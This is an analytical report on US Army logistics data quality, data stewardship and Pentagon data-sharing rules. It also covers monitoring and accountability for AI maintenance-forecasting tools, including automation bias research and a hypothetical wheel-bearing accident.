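Suppose the hour meter on an Army bulldozer reads 1,250.4. The operator writes the figure down, and a clerk types it into the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), the service's logistics software, when closing the dispatch record after the bulldozer returns. GCSS-Army feeds Vantage, according to the U.S. Army's *AMC enters a new era of data-driven logistics*. In Vantage, an analyst combines the operating hours with repair records, and a model uses the result to forecast which engines will fail.

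If a clerk misses the decimal point in a meter reading of 1,250.4 and types 12,504, the model treats the engine as ten times older than it is. People may not notice the error at first, because a meter reading doesn't require anyone to act. By contrast, under the field maintenance guide of the U.S. Army's logistics staff, a supervisor looks at any fault that the operator cannot fix, because somebody has to assign a mechanic to it.

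Ten days after a clerk enters a bulldozer's hours as 12,504, the meter shows 1,262, and the total appears to fall by 11,242 hours. The software could have queried the first figure when the clerk typed it by comparing the increase with the calendar, since a bulldozer can't run for more than 240 hours in ten days. This check would be better than rejecting any reading lower than the last one, which would reject the correct reading and keep the wrong one. It would still need an exception for when mechanics fit a new meter, which starts at zero.

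These errors are common. In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026) examined the odometer records of 4,097 Army bulldozers. About 62% of the machines had obvious anomalies, such as totals that went down, and more than 82% of the 196,516 observations were useless. That would leave fewer than nine usable readings per bulldozer on average. The article later applies the 82% to bulldozer records rather than single observations, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the problem is plainly large. The Marine Corps Association's *You Need Clean Data* points out that without good usage data, analysts cannot tell how worn an item is or connect its repairs to its use.

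The usage reading now matters even without a forecast. Pinder and Guerra (2025) report in *CECOM SEC enables GCSS-A for Army Equipment Service Optimization program* that the Army has moved many types of equipment from servicing at fixed dates to servicing by usage. If a bulldozer needs an oil change every 250 hours and a busy clerk keeps copying the previous reading, the records will never show that the oil change is due.

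At least five people or offices have some power over this one number.

| Action | Who can take it | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Define the field | The steward for maintenance data, probably in the Army's logistics staff | The definition must fit Army and Pentagon standards |
| Correct one reading | The unit that entered it | Someone there has to know how |
| Set the rules for updating readings | The steward | The system owner has to build them into the software |
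| Share the field | The functional data manager arranges access and the system owner grants it | Both follow the steward's access rules |
| Refuse its use in AI | The steward, by not approving the data product | Superiors can order the Army to share the data anyway |
| Refuse to act on the forecast | The mission owner | The wrong reading stays in the records |

The steward is probably the U.S. Army's deputy chief of staff for logistics, known as the G-4. *The Army Maintenance Management System (TAMMS) Users Manual* (2005) makes the G-4 responsible for policy on maintenance forms and records. The manual predates the present roles, so the G-4 may have passed the job to somebody else.

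Correcting a mileage reading takes some expertise. In the forum post *What is the step-by-step process for correcting mileage in GCSS-Army* (2023), a soldier asked how to fix a wrong entry because nobody nearby knew. The answer involved opening the vehicle's usage record, marking the bad reading for reversal and saving it. A forum post is weak evidence about the whole Army, but it suggests that a unit can make the correction itself if someone there knows the steps.

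The correction also has to reach every copy of the data. If the clerk fixes the reading in GCSS-Army, Vantage needs a fresh copy, and so does any vendor that took an extract last month. If an analyst fixes it only in Vantage, the forecast improves but GCSS-Army still schedules the oil change from the wrong figure. Correcting the original is much better. The Army's February 2024 rules on software interfaces (U.S. Army, 2024) require the system owner to tell the steward how data passing through an interface are used, which would at least help the steward find the copies.

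### Why soldiers enter bad data

Neither Army memorandum assigns a duty to the soldier who reads the meter or to that soldier's commander. By contrast, the Marine Corps Association's *Getting Logistics Data Right* holds responsible every Marine, military or civilian, who uses the Corps' version of the logistics system. This is partly right, because only the person at the meter can see the correct number. But when everyone is responsible, a steward has no particular person to call.

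Callahan and colleagues, who are Army data analysts, blame bad data on incentives more than carelessness. Soldiers who enter the data gain almost nothing from doing it well. Accurate entry takes time, and commanders reward complete reports whether or not they are accurate.

Their best example is mechanics' working hours. The Army expects its military mechanics to spend 50% of their time on recorded work and its civilian mechanics 85%, and it assesses commanders on those rates every quarter. In a typical month, more than half of the entries record a job as taking 0.1 or 0.2 hours (six or twelve minutes). Most entries for hands-on work are under an hour, even for tasks listed in the technical manual as taking several hours. A few implausibly large entries offset the tiny ones, so a commander who sees only the totals has no reason to worry. This makes Myers's hypothetical battalion, whose records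 hid its overwork, look quite realistic.

The problem dates back to at least 2012, when the RAND study *Equipment Sustainment Data in Standard Army Management Information Systems* (Colabella, Bower and colleagues) found that the Army's systems depended on manual entry, had few safeguards against mistakes and left units to check their own data. Fourteen years later, after several memoranda, Callahan and colleagues describe much the same problems. They call the move to Vantage a step in the right direction but argue that it does not address the underlying cause.

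They propose making good data useful to the person who enters them. The Army's experimental Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform replaced paper training files with software that shows mechanics their own progress and warns them of deadlines. Units across Army aviation have adopted it, and its developers have used the results to predict mechanics' skill. The article gives no error rate from before or after, so an improvement in the data is plausible but unmeasured. Similar software for the bulldozer might show its crew when the next service is due, so that a wrong reading would inconvenience the people who recorded it. A sensor that reported the hours automatically would be better still, although automatic totals can also be wrong, as they were for the Scania trucks.

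### Data with no clear leader

Stewardship works best where one organisation is already in charge of the subject. In Federal News Network's *Army targets mission command data as it refines data stewardship roles*, Markowitz gave the example of personnel data. The Army's personnel staff, the G-1, is the steward, and anyone with a problem in the pay system knows to go there. Army Cyber Command is an equally natural steward for cyber defence data.

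Mission command data, which commanders use to direct forces in the field, had "no clear leader", Markowitz said. MeriTalk dates the remark to an event on 15 November 2024, seven months after the memorandum that was meant to settle such questions. Units in the field produced the data, program offices built the software, one command wrote the doctrine and another planned for future wars. None of them handled the data from beginning to end. (The Army merged those two commands in October 2025, which leaves one fewer candidate but doesn't settle the matter.)

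The 18th Airborne Corps went to Europe, quickly built the command software it needed there, and then prepared to leave. The Army had to work out who would take over the tools. Markowitz said that units had months for such a handover in Iraq and Afghanistan, but might have hours in a modern war.

This gap affects supply forecasts more than gearboxes. To forecast a brigade's fuel use, a planner needs the number of working vehicles, which is logistics data, and the distance they will drive, which depends on the commander's plan. If the vehicle count looks wrong, the planner can call a steward. If the software that holds the plan starts recording distances in miles instead of kilometres, the fuel forecast will be about 38% too low, and it may be nobody's job to warn the planner. The 2025 memorandum leaves it to mission area data officers to define domains and appoint stewards, which gives them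 a way to fill the gap, but it does not specify who should fill it.

### The order to share

While the Army was deciding who governs its data, the Pentagon was taking away some of those governors' power to refuse to share it. The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021) set out five "data decrees". Components must share data as widely as possible, list it in a catalogue, provide automatic interfaces that other software can read, store it in a form that does not depend on particular hardware or software, and protect it with good security. The memorandum also gave the chief data officer, whose job later became part of the CDAO, access to all of the department's data.

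None of the five decrees requires the data to be correct. The memorandum says elsewhere that data must be "trustworthy", but a component could obey every decree without correcting the bulldozer records.

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War ordered the CDAO to enforce the decrees. Each component had 30 days, until 8 February, to submit its current catalogue of data, interfaces and means of access at every classification level. The 2021 memorandum had already required such catalogues, so the new deadline suggests that compliance had been patchy for almost five years.

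A catalogue lets an analyst see that the bulldozer hours exist, but it doesn't grant access to them. Its coverage also depends on each service's rules. The U.S. Army's *Expanded Guidance on the Mandatory Implementation of Army Data Services Requirements* (2024) covers only data for use across the Army or between commands, and lets stewards and mission area data officers grant exemptions. A battalion would not have to list its own spreadsheet of engine faults, even though it may well be more accurate than the official record.

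The strategy also changed how the department handles refusals to share data. The CDAO may direct the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies a CDAO request must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who will then "remediate or escalate" to the Deputy Secretary.

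Two details of this procedure favour release. The text doesn't mention the under secretary agreeing with a refusal, although presumably that can happen. And since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the same under secretary, so a steward who refuses must justify the refusal to the requester's boss. But the procedure covers only denials of the CDAO's own requests, so a vendor or neighbouring command that is refused data would first have to persuade the CDAO to ask on its behalf.

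Inside the Army, a unit that wants to keep its business or readiness data out of Vantage faces a similar test. The September 2025 order called moving this data to Vantage "not optional" and set a deadline of 31 March 2026. Any organisation seeking an exception must explain the cost and the effect on its mission to the Army's chief information officer, who weighs factors such as cybersecurity.

### Is it hoarding?

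Secretary Hegseth complained of "data hoarding" in January, according to *Department of War* (2026), a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government. The complaint has some merit. For example, it is hard to believe that a security review alone explains why the Defense Logistics Agency delayed sharing one segment of its energy data for more than a year.

Officials can hoard data without bad motives. A steward who releases data may be blamed if they leak, whereas the consequences of a refusal fall on an analyst elsewhere who can't make a forecast. A cautious steward will therefore refuse too often. The seven-day rule changes this incentive because a steward must now write to an under secretary to refuse, but can release data without explanation. That should reduce hoarding, but it could also lead stewards to release data they have good reason to protect.

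Poor quality is the weakest of the usual reasons for refusing to share data. Callahan and colleagues found the impossible bulldozer readings only because they had access to them. If a steward had withheld the readings out of embarrassment, the errors would still be there and fewer people would know. A steward can release the data with a warning that 62% of the machines have anomalies, and separately decline to approve the data for training a model. The department's orders deal mostly with access, which is a separate question from fitness for use.

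Privacy is a better reason for refusing to share data, but it usually justifies withholding only some of it. A readiness forecast may require the number of soldiers in a battalion who are medically unfit to deploy, say 30 of 400, but it rarely requires their names or diagnoses. The Privacy Act, which the strategy cannot override, generally lets an agency share personal records with its own staff only if the staff need them for their duties. The steward could reasonably provide the monthly total and withhold the individual records.

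Security is the strongest reason, especially when someone wants to combine data sets. Suppose parts orders show that a tank battalion is waiting for 14 engines, leave records show that a third of its mechanics are away, and a training calendar shows that it has cancelled an exercise. A clerk might see any one of these facts in routine work, but an enemy who had all three could guess that the battalion will not be fit to fight this month. US classification rules therefore allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something more. The Army's 2025 memorandum likewise requires functional data managers to hold the clearance their work needs, including when somebody is aggregating data.

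A forecasting tool makes this harder to manage because it works by combining data. The steward for parts orders may not know what the other two data sets contain. Only someone who can see all three can judge the risk of combining them, and seven days is not long to find that person and get an answer. A single platform also means that an intruder might need to break in only once, although one platform may be easier to guard than dozens.

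The strategy permits release only within security guidelines, so a steward with a serious security objection should be able to block it. But the strategy does not specify who answers if the CDAO overrules the steward and the data leak, or if a model trained on data the steward had called unreliable leads the military to ground the wrong helicopters.

### When a contractor holds the data

A steward can share or correct only the data the service holds. For many weapons, the contractor holds the technical data, such as engineering drawings and how much wear a part can tolerate. Forecast International's *The U.S. Armed Services Have a Vehicle Serviceability Problem on Their Hands* (2025) summarises a GAO review of 18 Army and Marine Corps vehicles. Mission capable rates had fallen for 16 of them since fiscal year 2015, and GAO listed data rights among the causes, along with parts shortages and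 reduced depot maintenance. These causes overlap, because a service that lacks the drawings for a scarce part cannot easily have another company make it.

American procurement rules generally tie the government's rights in technical data to who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it may use the data as it likes and give them to a rival manufacturer. If the company paid, the government may use the data internally but usually cannot hand them to a competitor. If they shared the funding, the government's rights fall in between. An important exception lets the government freely use the data needed to operate and maintain equipment, whoever paid for the development, but it does not cover detailed manufacturing data. So the Army can normally use and copy the instructions for changing a gearbox but may have no right to share the details of how to make one.

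A right to data is also of little use if the service does not have the files. The contract has to require the company to deliver them. If it does not, the service may have to negotiate later with the only company that has them. The decrees declare all of the department's data a shared resource, but a memorandum cannot make a contractor's private drawings part of that data.

A trained model is a harder case because it combines the Army's property with the vendor's. The Army owns the repair records. The vendor cleaned them, chose which rows to leave out and trained the model, setting the values of its millions of numerical weights. The usual rules were written for drawings and ordinary software, before modern machine learning, so a service that wants the weights or the cleaned training table should name them in the contract. If it buys a commercial product, it will usually get the same licence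 as any other customer.

If the Army can use the vendor's model but not inspect its internals, its engineers can still learn a lot by testing it. They can feed in records of 1,000 old gearboxes whose outcomes they know and count the model's errors. They can also change one field at a time, for instance by multiplying the operating hours by ten, to see how much a typing mistake would change the forecast. They can correct for some faults without changing the model. If the test shows that every score is twice the real risk, a squadron that wants to act at a real risk of 10% can wait for a score of 20%.

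Correcting the source data does not change what the model has already learned. If the vendor trained it on bulldozer readings with misplaced decimal points, fixing the readings in GCSS-Army will improve the inputs to the next forecast, but the model will keep the false patterns until somebody retrains it. Without the cleaned training table, the Army can't check whether the vendor had already removed the bad rows. It has to ask the vendor, and what the vendor must do about the errors depends on the contract. The 2024 memorandum's requirement to check contractors' data against their contracts would have helped here.

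To get around a vendor that won't help, the January strategy requires program managers to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's support. The Army could then leave the old model closed and plug in a competitor's. This is realistic for a narrow forecasting model, which is fairly cheap to train. But the competitor would need good records to train on, and if only the first vendor kept a cleaned copy, the competitor would have to start again from the clerks' original readings.

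## Who watches a tool in use, and can they tell when it is wrong?

Suppose a software update makes the vibration sensors on a helicopter fleet read slightly low. The data steward's staff could see that average vibration fell across the fleet within a week. The vendor, or the system owner who runs the model, could see that it flags fewer gearboxes. The squadrons would find gearboxes failing without warning. Each change could have a cause other than the sensors. The fleet may have flown gentler missions, mechanics may have just replaced the worst gearboxes, and any squadron can have a run of bad luck. Someone who saw all three changes together would quickly suspect the sensors, but the work is usually divided so that nobody sees all three.

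Only the squadron knows what happened to the equipment, but one squadron has very little evidence of whether the tool has degraded. In the earlier example of hidden degradation, missed failures rose from 4 a month to 10 across 1,000 parts. A squadron with 50 of those parts would go from one missed failure every five months to one every two months, and in most months it would see none, whether or not the tool had degraded. An office that pooled reports from the whole fleet could detect the change much more easily, because a tool that had not degraded would miss ten or more failures by chance in only about one month in 120.

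### What the rules require

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) has the fullest list of monitoring duties. It separates drift in a model's inputs from drift in how those inputs relate to the predictions. An agency should decide how much of each it will accept and how often it will check, with more frequent checks where a wrong output could do more harm.

The agency should also log each problem, how it responded and what effect that had. It should decide what would lead it to retire the tool and under what conditions it could use the tool somewhere new. One expert GAO consulted said that a model trained on 2019 traffic might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic. A war can make a maintenance model outdated in much the same way.

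GAO suggests that auditors check monitoring by interviewing people such as developers, quality-assurance and operational engineers, program managers and data scientists. It lists data stewards separately, for questions about data, and commanders are on neither list. An auditor who interviewed only the people listed could approve a monitoring plan without talking to anyone whose aircraft had broken down. The framework is also voluntary, so an agency that ignores it breaks no rule, though GAO can still criticise the agency.

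*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a binding Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, requires a program manager to plan for the tool's life after fielding and set the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and list the measures that testers must recheck as the system changes, for example when it gets new sensors or data feeds. Testers must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version of the model.

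Several logistics tools probably fall outside the manual. It covers systems bought through the department's acquisition process, so it may not cover a forecasting tool built by a unit's own analysts. It also excludes generative AI, which appears to leave out the Army's new maintenance assistant. It gives duties to program managers, testers and senior officials, but not to the commander who relies on the forecasts or the steward who governs the data. The rules may also change soon, because GAO noted in March 2026 that the department planned to revise its test policies for weapon systems by the end of the year.

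The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is only guidance, but it is more explicit about the cost. A program normally shrinks or disbands its test team once a system is in use. The guidebook warns that an AI program will have to keep and fund its team, and that the government will need contract terms guaranteeing it access to test information. The Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, recommends also monitoring users for misuse, mistakes and "deskilling", the loss of skills they no longer practise.

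### Five events that can spoil a forecast

In the table, "rule" marks an entry based on the test manual, the Army's 2025 data memorandum or the presidential memorandum of June 2026. "Inferred" marks an entry based only on who has the relevant information or authority.

| Event | Who should notice | Who must be told | Who may suspend the tool | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor feed changes | System owner, who ensures data quality in the Army (rule); steward (inferred) | Testers, who must check some measures again (rule); mission owners (inferred) | Mission owner for one unit; system owner for all (inferred) | Inspections or fixed replacement intervals (inferred) |
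| Units report late | System owner, as a matter of data quality (rule, in the Army) | Steward and every mission owner who uses the forecast (inferred) | Mission owner (inferred) | Last complete report, updated by telephone, or a planner's estimate (inferred) |
| The developer retrains the model | Program manager, who must set triggers for new tests (rule) | Testers (rule); mission owners (inferred) | Program manager, by holding back the new version (inferred) | Previous version (rule) |
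| Somebody moves the threshold | Whoever controls the setting (inferred) | Mission owner, before the change (inferred) | Mission owner (inferred) | Previous threshold (inferred) |
| The vendor updates its software | Vendor (inferred) | The government, which must approve material changes to systems that troops depend on (rule); mission owners (inferred) | Program manager, by refusing the update (inferred) | Previous version (rule), if the vendor still supports it (inferred) |

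Every entry about suspension is an inference. The test manual calls for a means to disengage a misbehaving system but does not say who should decide to use it. A squadron commander can presumably stop acting on the forecasts, since relying on them was the commander's decision, but that would not stop other squadrons from using them. An authorizing official can take a system off the network for security reasons, but not for inaccuracy.

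The right fallback also depends on what caused the fault. If retraining caused it, returning to last month's model is sensible. If the sensors have changed, the old model will make errors on their data too, and the squadron needs a method that doesn't use those sensors.

Late reports can distort the forecast for a whole unit as well as for a single gearbox. If 15 of a brigade's 200 trucks broke down this week but the paperwork won't arrive until next week, a readiness forecast made today starts 7.5 percentage points too high.

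A change to the threshold is the easiest event to overlook, because the data and the model stay the same. Suppose mechanics complain about false alarms and an engineer raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. Gearboxes with a 15% chance of failure now stay in the aircraft, although the costs in the earlier example justify replacing them. The manual requires the monitoring plan to cover "changes to design", but a program manager could reasonably argue that the threshold is not part of the design.

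A unit could avoid much of the argument over who suspends what by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, much as GAO recommends for drift. For the fleet of 1,000 parts, the trigger might be nine missed failures in a month. A healthy tool would set it off by chance about once in four years. The degraded tool would set it off in the first month about two times in three, and within two months nearly nine times in ten. The trigger should start an investigation rather than switch the tool off automatically, because heavier flying would also raise the count and a degraded tool can still be better than the fallback.

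Fallbacks need upkeep too. If fixed intervals require 100 replacements a month and the tool asked for only 65, a depot that stocked parts according to the tool will be 35 short in the first month after the tool is suspended. Planners who have not estimated fuel use by hand for three years may be slow at it. In wartime, a unit might need its fallback at short notice. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports a warning from Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, that an enemy could disable AI tools by attacking the connections they depend on. A fallback on the same network would fail along with the tool. The obvious precaution is to practise with the tool switched off, as crews practise navigating without satellites.

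### When many missions share one platform

The Maven Smart System doesn't fit the table's assumption that each tool has its own program manager and a known group of users. The software company Palantir built it, and the department has used it mainly for intelligence and targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

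Maven has also spread into general data work. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that its uses now included logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley admitted to Harper's conference audience that the department was much better at tactical uses than at connecting its supply-chain data. GAO's framework recommends setting conditions before a system's use expands like this. GAO gives the example of a medical AI system that works in one hospital but may do badly in another with different patients.

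A shared platform could make monitoring easier. If the platform held sensor readings, model scores and repair records in one place, one analyst could see the three changes that the steward, vendor and squadron now see separately. But someone still has to have that job and know which missions depend on what.

Suppose a parts forecast, a readiness dashboard and a budget model all use the same feed of truck mileage, and an error makes every truck look 10% more worn than it is. The parts planner wants to cut the feed before the depot orders too much. The readiness staff might prefer a slightly wrong number to a blank screen before tomorrow's briefing. The planner can stop using the forecast, but only the platform's managers can cut the feed, and that would cut it for everyone. No published rule seems to settle such a dispute.

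Platform-wide statistics can also hide a local failure. If 20 units receive equal numbers of flags and 25% of the flags are right, a collapse to 5% in one unit lowers the average only to 24%. A single alert threshold is also wrong for at least some units when their costs differ. A squadron for which a failure costs ten times as much as a replacement should act when the probability of failure reaches 10%, while a unit for which it costs three times as much should wait for 33%.

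Maven may also remove the fallback. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the summary of Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. This probably saved money and retyping, but a planner who used one of those systems as a fallback no longer has it.

It is unclear who runs the platform. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after a presidential order that agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven program. The office's website now lists only its head and deputy. The Pentagon presumably knows who is in charge, and a planner with a faulty feed would probably start with a help desk. But if the help desk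 can't decide whether to cut a feed that three missions share, the planner needs to know who can.

The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM-50H — Advanced AI Engineering* (2026), a draft training manual from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, would keep an AI tool out of service on Maven unless it had a named owner who had accepted the documented risk, a steward's clearance to use the data and a defined process for human review. Tools that link several AI agents would have to stop work after repeated errors and alert the owner if a reviewer had not responded within a set time, such as 24 hours. The draft is marked unofficial and not for operational use, so it is not binding. The minimum conditions it sets for halting linked agents also cover crashes, endless loops and time-outs, but a plausible but wrong forecast of a battalion's readiness would not trigger any of them.

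### Do people catch the mistakes?

Most of these safeguards ultimately rely on a person to notice that a forecast looks wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

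In a 2022 experiment, before most people had used a modern chatbot, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most experience.

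*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were compared with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to recognise the aircraft by their wings, wing tips and tail, did five practice rounds and then did ten more rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random and could change their answer.

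In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the young civilians 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The sample sizes suggest that these percentages count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. If so, the rates for only the rounds with wrong advice were about twice as high.

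Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may have made the cadets more discerning, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The experiment may therefore mostly show that people who are good at a task follow fewer bad recommendations. If so, an experienced mechanic would probably follow fewer of them than a clerk who has just taken over fuel planning.

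The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

Other experiments differ on how common automation bias is, possibly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their own work. Findings on time pressure are just as mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology. It also cites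 evidence that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when it differed from the software's.

### Mechanics and planners

None of these experiments tested a mechanic responding to a flagged gearbox. A mechanic is an expert doing a familiar job, usually has hours rather than seconds, and can look at the part, all of which should reduce over-reliance. Accepting the tool's advice also means days of work while ignoring it takes none, the reverse of the annotation experiment. So it is not surprising that the crew of the USS Mason passed over prompts and that Army and Air Force maintainers resisted replacing parts that still worked.

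False alarms make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, reports that research on automation often traces disuse, the neglect of a useful aid, to false alarms. A mechanic can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. In the earlier example, a mechanic who remembered the 49 unnecessary warnings and ignored every flag from the healthy tool would usually be right, but the fleet would lose the tool's whole saving. The mechanic should therefore still act on the next warning.

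Errors of omission are a bigger worry for mechanics, because checking a part that the tool has not flagged takes effort and seems pointless. A better tool may increase the danger, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. After two years without a missed failure, a squadron might start to treat unflagged parts as if they had been inspected.

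Planners are probably more likely than mechanics to over-rely on a tool, because they cannot inspect next month's fuel consumption the way a mechanic can inspect a part. The 2025 survey notes that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, perhaps because those are harder to judge. If a tool forecasts 60,000 litres a day and the planner has no independent figure, the easiest thing to do is accept it. So the same army could have planners who accept bad forecasts and mechanics who ignore good ones, and a general warning to trust AI less would lead the mechanics to ignore even more of them.

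### Which remedies work?

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the tool's is among the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence for it. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before getting advice, so over-reliance may be higher where people see the tool's flag first. Recording an estimate is little extra work for a planner. One who writes down 40,000 litres and then sees 60,000 has a reason to ask why. At the end of each month, staff can compare both numbers with what the unit used, which over a year or two would show which estimates deserve more weight.

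The method works less well in a hangar. At five minutes for each part, judging the 65 flagged parts independently would take about five and a half hours a month, which is manageable. But the missed failures are among the other 935 parts, and judging those would take 78 hours. Sampling 50 of them would turn up one of the four missed failures only about one month in five. Scheduled inspections protect better against missed failures, so a service should be slow to cancel them on the grounds that a tool has done well.

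Explanations can increase over-reliance on a tool, but they reduce it when checking the tool's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A mechanic can check an explanation such as "metal particles in the last two oil samples", but not a ranking of the 40 variables that most affected the score, even though the ranking looks more thorough. This fits the research that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which the most effective designs led people to verify the output for themselves.

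The evidence on showing uncertainty is less direct. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the descriptions were no guide to its accuracy. A screen that still describes a model as "validated" after its sensors have changed could therefore mislead a careful officer more than a careless one. The experiment doesn't show whether a mechanic would make good use of a figure such as "12% chance of failure".

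Training is the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Roberts wants the Defense Logistics Agency's staff trained to trust AI "appropriately". Training could explain the cadets' results, but so could their skill at the task. The Navy's test aboard the USS Mason did not separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. A trial could do so by coaching only some crews while giving all of them the same version of the software.

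The most promising way to get mechanics to stop ignoring good forecasts may be to tell them what the depot found when it took apart the components they removed. A mechanic who removes a working gearbox on a computer's advice and never hears about it again can't tell whether the advice was right. If the teardown report includes a photograph of a cracked gear tooth, the mechanic will find the next flag easier to believe. If the reports keep showing no faults, the mechanics will have a good reason to complain, and whoever monitors the tool should want to hear from them.

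## Who answers when a bad forecast does harm?

Answering for a bad forecast can mean explaining what went wrong, correcting it, facing discipline or paying for the damage. In the military, these responsibilities usually fall to different people. An engineer with access to the model can explain the error, and the system owner or the vendor can correct it. The mechanic and the commander are most likely to face discipline, and taxpayers cover most of the cost.

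### A truck loses a wheel

The fiscal 2026 defence act directs the Army, Navy and Air Force to set up pilot programs that use AI to improve ground vehicle maintenance, according to Lawfare. Suppose an Army battalion in such a program has a tool that forecasts wheel-bearing failures from temperature sensors in the hubs. The system owner installs an update that makes the newest sensors report in Celsius, while the model still treats readings as Fahrenheit. When a failing bearing reaches 230°F, the sensor now sends 110, which the model processes as a cool 110°F. The estimated chance of failure drops from 35% to 1%, so the tool doesn't flag the truck. Because only some trucks have the new sensors, flags across the fleet fall by just a fifth.

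In April a mechanic inspects one of these trucks and signs that it is fit to drive. The commander, who has recently reported the battalion's trucks as ready, sends the truck on a road march. The bearing seizes, a wheel comes off, and a soldier in the back breaks her spine.

| Person | What they knew | What they could control | Rules that could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | The truck passed the required checks and had no flag | Could check the hub by hand, or refuse to sign | Military law on neglect and false statements |
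| Commander | No truck in the column had a flag | Could keep hand inspections, or leave the truck behind | The same, plus command responsibility |
| Data steward | Average hub temperature had dropped in March | Could warn the system owner and users | Army data policy; workplace or military discipline |
| Program manager | The vendor's monthly report showed fewer flags | Could order a new test | The Pentagon's test manual; workplace or military discipline |
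| Authorizing official | The update had passed its security checks | Could take the system off the network for security reasons | Security rules only |
| Vendor | The model was raising fewer flags | Could make the software reject implausible temperatures | The contract, fraud law and perhaps a lawsuit |
| System owner | The update changed the sensor software | Could reverse the update | Army data policy; workplace or military discipline |

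The steward, the program manager and the vendor had each seen something odd but had no authority over the truck, and the mechanic and the commander, who could have kept it in the yard, had seen nothing wrong.

An investigator would have to establish whether the Celsius error caused a particular miss, because the tool misses some failures even when it works properly. In the earlier example of 1,000 parts, missed failures rose from 4 to 10 when the tool degraded. If the tool would have missed 4 of those 10 anyway, the error accounts for the other 6, so there is a 60% chance that it caused any one miss. That would meet the standard American civil courts generally apply, which is that a claim must be more likely true than not. If sensitivity had dropped only to 65%, the tool would have missed 7 failures and the chance would be 3 in 7, or 43%, which falls short of that standard.

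For one particular truck, engineers can convert the readings back to Fahrenheit, run the same version of the model again and see whether it flags the hub. That works only if somebody kept the readings, the model and the threshold in use that day. If the vendor hosts the model and the contract doesn't require the vendor to keep them, engineers may be unable to reconstruct the forecast.

After a serious accident, the armed services generally conduct a safety investigation and a separate legal investigation, which gathers evidence for discipline and claims. Safety investigators look only for ways to prevent another accident. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the department doesn't allow commanders to base punishment on those protected statements. So the mechanic can tell a safety investigator that nobody in the motor pool checks hubs any more without giving prosecutors a confession.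 The steward's staff would have similar reasons to be frank about an email they never followed up.

### Who faces discipline?

Military law can punish a service member for simple neglect. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to do it properly, whether on purpose or through neglect. Neglect that causes death or grievous injury can bring up to 18 months' confinement. Ineptitude is a defence, so a mechanic who checked a hub carefully but misjudged how hot it was has not committed the offence.

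A false signature is more serious, because Article 107 allows up to five years' confinement for knowingly signing a false official record with intent to deceive. If the mechanic ticked a box for a hub check that never happened, the article could apply regardless of the tool's forecast. If the battalion had dropped the hub check because the tool was supposed to cover it, the mechanic's signature was honest and the investigation should turn to whoever made that decision.

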